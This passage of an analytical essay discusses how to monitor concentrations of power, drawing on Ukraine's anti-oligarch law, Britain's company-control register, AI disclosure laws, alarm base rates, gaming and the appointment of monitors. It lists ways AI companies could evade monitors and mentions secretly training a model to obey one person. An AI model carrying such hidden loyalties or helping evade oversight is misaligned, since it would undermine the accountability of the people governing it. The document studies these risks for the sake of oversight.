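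Because only three criteria were required, people could not avoid qualifying just by staying out of politics. But a very rich monopolist who owned no media and took no visible part in politics would still not qualify, even if ministers always did what he wanted.

According to Richter (2023), in *Venice Commission*, oligarchs on the list could not finance political parties or take part in large privatisations, and they had to declare their assets. Officials had to declare their contacts with anyone on the list. This last rule is the most interesting for a monitor, because it would create a record of conversations that usually leave none. But officials would make the declarations themselves and could leave out the most important conversations.

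The law also changed who owned Ukraine's media before anyone had applied it. In November 2021 the former president Petro Poroshenko transferred his two television channels to a company owned by journalists and managers. In July 2022 Rinat Akhmetov, the country's richest man, gave up his media business, and his company blamed the law. The Kyiv Independent's *Venice Commission recommends Ukraine postpones anti-oligarch law* reports that the Russian invasion was costing him half his assets by then, so he may have had other reasons too.

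Parliament had foreseen that owners might sell to a friend, so a former owner still counted as having influence over the media if the buyer did not have "an impeccable business reputation". But a reputable editor may still take the former owner's calls. Selling removes the evidence of his influence, so a researcher who saw only the sale could not tell whether he had kept it.

The National Security and Defence Council, which the president chairs, had the job of deciding who was an oligarch. The Venice Commission, a body of constitutional lawyers that advises the Council of Europe, accepted that private individuals can have dangerous amounts of influence but worried that this would let a government misuse the list against its opponents. Ukrinform's *Venice Commission notes “punitive” nature of “deoligarchization law”* reports that the commission preferred competition policy, media pluralism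 and action against corruption and money laundering.

The government had decided that the register would open three months after it received the commission's final opinion. That opinion, issued in June 2023, recommended against implementing the law. This put Ukraine in an awkward position because, according to European Pravda's *Venice Commission recommends Ukraine postpone anti-oligarchy law until war is over* (2023), the European Union had made the law one of its conditions for progress towards membership.

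### Who controls a company?

Britain's register of people with significant control, which opened in 2016, covers most British companies. It includes anyone who holds more than 25 per cent of a company's shares or votes, or who can appoint or remove most of its directors. It also includes anyone with "significant influence or control" over the company by other means.

The government's *Statutory guidance on the meaning of “significant influence or control” over companies* (2026) comes close to defining informal power. A person has significant influence if they can ensure that a company "generally adopts the activities which they desire". The guidance gives the example of a founder who no longer has many shares but whose advice the other shareholders almost always follow. A right to control a company counts even if its holder never uses it, so the guidance avoids the exercise fallacy.

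The guidance then makes exceptions for suppliers, customers, lenders, professional advisers and directors, unless the relationship is unusual. If OpenAI had been a British company in November 2023, the register would have listed the nonprofit as its controller, but probably not Sam Altman or the employees who helped bring him back.

Companies have to work out who controls them and report it, and *Register of people with significant control*, the government's advice for the people concerned, warns that breaking the rules may be a crime. But the threshold for shareholdings leaves gaps. Gateley's *The PSC regime is no longer new* points out that a person with exactly 25 per cent of the shares does not meet it. Four friends could each own a quarter of a company and make every decision together without any of them meeting the threshold. The rules on joint arrangements may cover them if they have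 agreed to act together, but someone would have to admit or discover the agreement.

For years, officials hardly checked what companies told them. In 2018 the campaign group Global Witness reported that more than 4,000 of the people on the register were under the age of two. That year the government also announced its first conviction for filing false company information. The defendant, Kevin Brewer, had registered companies with politicians as directors to show how easy it was. Britain has since introduced identity checks. These should keep invented people off the register, but a real person with a valid passport can still pose as the controller of a company on someone else's behalf.

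The United States began collecting similar information in 2024 but did not publish it. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies and citizens, leaving only some foreign companies to report. The original law had already exempted large companies with staff and offices in the country, so it would have revealed little about the leading AI developers. Still, the 2025 exemption shows how quickly a government can undo a monitoring scheme, even one passed by a legislature.

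### What AI companies have to disclose

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that most duties on AI developers begin when they release a system, and that the law requires little disclosure about systems they use internally. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is a partial exception. Since January 2026, developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train the largest models have had to publish a safety framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally and how they make sure staff follow the framework.

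These companies must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of those internal risks, normally every three months. The public cannot obtain the summaries through a records request. SB 53 protects some employees who report serious dangers, and their reports may be more useful to a monitor than any document a company writes about itself.

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, so the definition would not cover a chief executive who used an unreleased model to outmanoeuvre his own board. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows California's law closely but gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of 15 days.

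Companies that have signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must give the European Commission a report on each of their most capable models, often including tests by outside evaluators. The public sees at most a summary. Signatories must always consider four risks: loss of control over AI, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Manipulation could help someone gain power, but the code does not require signatories to assess who would gain it. Stix and colleagues argue that some existing rules could in theory cover internal deployment, which suggests that a company's lawyers could dispute this.

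Companies went further in some voluntary promises. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed Anthropic to letting third-party evaluators work inside the company, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month six technology companies signed a White House accord that provides for outside auditors, though nobody can enforce it in court.

How much these evaluators learn will depend on what the companies let them see. The table sets out some possibilities.

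| What might shift power | What the law requires companies to disclose | What an evaluator inside the company might learn |
|---|---|---|
| The company keeps its best model to itself | Summaries of catastrophic risks, sent to California officials | How capable the model is and which teams use it |
| Executives use a version without safeguards | Probably nothing, unless it creates a catastrophic risk | Who used it, if the company keeps access logs and shares them |
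| Someone trains a model to obey them secretly | General descriptions of how the company protects its models | Signs of tampering in tests or training records |
| Staff stop objecting because AI could replace them | Nothing | What they will say in confidence |
| Trustees drop an objection because they expect to lose | Nothing | Probably nothing, unless the evaluator talks to the trustees |

An evaluator hired to look for dangerous capabilities might have no reason to ask about the last two. Evaluators may also miss the people around the model if they test only the model, or miss the model if they read only the minutes. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* warns that no single checkpoint is enough when an AI system can change code that other systems depend on and start training runs that affect later models.

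Even with full access to a company's records, an evaluator could not tell what a director would have done if she had not been afraid of the founders. The records may also leave out a promise two people made in conversation, or a threat that everyone understood but nobody stated.

### How often would an alarm be right?

In this invented example, a monitor watches 2,000 cases, each covering one organisation for one year. Power shifts to a smaller group in 100 of them (5 per cent). The monitor raises an alarm in 80 per cent of those 100 cases, but also in 10 per cent of the 1,900 cases where nothing important has changed.

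The monitor gets 80 correct alarms and 190 false ones. The chance that any one alarm is right is therefore

80 ÷ (80 + 190) = 0.30

Even if a monitoring scheme catches four out of five real shifts in power, about 70 per cent of its alarms are false, because real shifts are so rare that even a low false-alarm rate produces more false alarms than true ones. An alarm is therefore a good reason to investigate someone, but not to punish them.

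If the monitor adds a second indicator that is just as accurate and makes its mistakes independently, both alarms will go off in 80 per cent of the 80 real shifts the first indicator detected, which is 64, and in 10 per cent of its 190 false alarms, which is 19. When both go off, the chance of a real shift is 64 ÷ 83, or about 77 per cent. If the second indicator makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, it adds no information.

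| Evidence | Real shifts | False alarms | Chance that the alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 80 | 190 | 30% |
| Two alarms with independent errors | 64 | 19 | 77% |
| Two alarms that share half their false alarms | 64 | 95 | 40% |
| Two alarms with identical errors | 80 | 190 | 30% |

Many indicators of AI-related power would share errors. Estimates of who owns AI chips and who uses them depend on the same chip sales figures, so if those figures are wrong, both estimates may move in the wrong direction. Two expert panels can also repeat the same mistake if their members read the same newspapers. A sudden rise in one company's computing capacity and a complaint from an engineer who had no access to the capacity estimates are more likely to be independent evidence, unless the engineer complained because she had read about the company's new data centre.

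Waiting for two independent alarms also raises the number of missed shifts from 20 to 36 out of 100. A monitor that responds to either alarm catches 96, but it investigates 361 cases where nothing has changed. The right choice depends on the consequences of an alarm. Many false alarms are acceptable if an investigator only asks a few questions, but not if a court can break up a company.

The absence of an alarm is also evidence. With one indicator, there is no alarm in 1,730 cases, and power has really shifted in only 20 of them, so the chance of a shift falls from the original 5 per cent to about 1.2 per cent when no alarm sounds. This assumes that hidden shifts are as easy to detect as visible ones. If a hidden shift is observationally equivalent to no shift, the alarm is equally likely to go off in either case. An alarm that went off in 10 per cent of real shifts and 10 per cent of other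 cases would leave the chance of a shift at 5 per cent whether it sounded or not.

A real monitor would not know any of these numbers precisely. A single alarm would be right about 7 per cent of the time if power shifted in 1 per cent of cases, and about 67 per cent of the time if it shifted in 20 per cent. Researchers also have no agreed list of past AI-related power shifts on which to test the detection rate. They could try their indicators on older cases, such as the rise of the Medici or Deng Xiaoping's last years, but they would have to score those cases without using what they know about the outcomes.

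### Gaming the measures

People who know how a monitor measures power can change the measurements without giving up any power. Knutsen and colleagues give an example from election fraud. People who invent vote totals tend to use some digits too often, so researchers look for unusual patterns in the second digits of official results. Once researchers publish the test, officials who want to cheat can use random digits.

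An AI company could evade a monitoring scheme if it knew what the scheme measured. If the monitor counted the chips each firm used, the company could rent chips through several smaller firms. If inspectors read email, it could move sensitive conversations to the phone. If the monitor counted decisions that AI made without human approval, the company could have an employee approve them all without reviewing them.

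Suppose gaming halves the detection rate in the earlier example from 80 to 40 per cent. Honest organisations have no reason to change their behaviour, so there are still 190 false alarms. The share of alarms that are correct therefore falls to 17 per cent. The absence of an alarm also becomes less reassuring, because power has shifted in 3.4 per cent of the cases that raise no alarm, up from 1.2 per cent.

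A monitor could make gaming harder by keeping some of its indicators secret, changing them from year to year, or making unannounced visits. But people cannot easily defend themselves against a secret test, and outside researchers cannot check whether the monitor has applied it fairly. As a reasonable compromise, the monitor could publish the kinds of power it looks for, choose at random which records to inspect, and explain the evidence to anyone it accuses.

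Indicators that are hard to fake would also help. A company can quickly rewrite its policy on access to a model, but it would find it much harder to make the evidence from several rivals, a hostile former employee and its own access logs support the same false story.

### Compared with when, and for whom?

Whether a monitor finds a shift can depend on the choice of baseline. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) puts democracy for the average person in the world back at its 1978 level. The average country has done better. The two measures differ because weighting scores by population makes populous countries count for more. Little and Meng found that their own index also fell from about 2018 when weighted by population, but that the fall depended heavily on India and China.

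Suppose a world has ten countries. One has 1.4 billion people, and its democracy score falls by 0.2. The other nine have 20 million people each, and their scores each rise by 0.1. The average across countries rises by 0.07, but the average weighted by population falls by about 0.17. Researchers need the country average to study how often governments resist a would-be autocrat, and the population-weighted average to study how many people live under autocracy.

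Anyone monitoring AI would have to decide whether a change at a company with a million chips should count for more than the same change at a university with a thousand. They would also have to choose a starting date. Many more groups have trained very expensive models since 2020 than in the two decades before, which looks like power spreading. But the five largest owners of AI chips have increased their share since the start of 2024. Someone could therefore choose the earlier date to reassure the public or the later one to alarm it.

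Short comparisons can also miss slow changes. Knutsen and colleagues found that a global trend in V-Dem's scores was hard to see from one year to the next, while many more countries showed clear declines over ten years. If a company's market share rose by two percentage points a year for a decade, an alarm that needed a five-point annual rise would never go off. The monitor could avoid this by comparing each year with several earlier ones, which it should choose before seeing the results.

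### Who appoints the monitor?

A monitor may avoid finding anything that would embarrass the people who can dismiss it. If an AI company chooses and pays its evaluators and can replace them, they have the same reason to soften their reports as testers who want to keep their access to a model.

Letting the government appoint the monitor solves that problem but makes the government itself harder to monitor. Ukraine's law would have let a council chaired by the president decide whose political donations to ban. Under the White House accord, President Trump said he would name someone to oversee companies' commitments. That person might challenge a company, but would find it much harder to report that the president was using AI to gain power over Congress or the courts.

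As Richter recounts, the Venice Commission called this difficulty "the great paradox" of laws against oligarchs. If courts and officials are strong enough to apply such a law fairly, the country can use more general measures instead. If oligarchs have already captured them, the law will either fail or be used as a weapon. The paradox is less of a problem for a monitor that only collects and publishes evidence, because such a monitor has less power to abuse. It can also start work while the courts are still independent, though it might not survive long after they lose that independence.

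No appointment process removes the conflict, but several would make it harder for one person to control the result. Parliament, the courts and a group of universities could each choose some of the monitor's members, who would serve fixed terms and could be removed early only for proven misconduct. The monitor could have several years' funding in advance and the right to publish without permission. It would still be vulnerable if all those institutions came under the same influence, as Cosimo de' Medici's Florence shows, so outside researchers and journalists would need access to enough of its evidence to reach their own conclusions.
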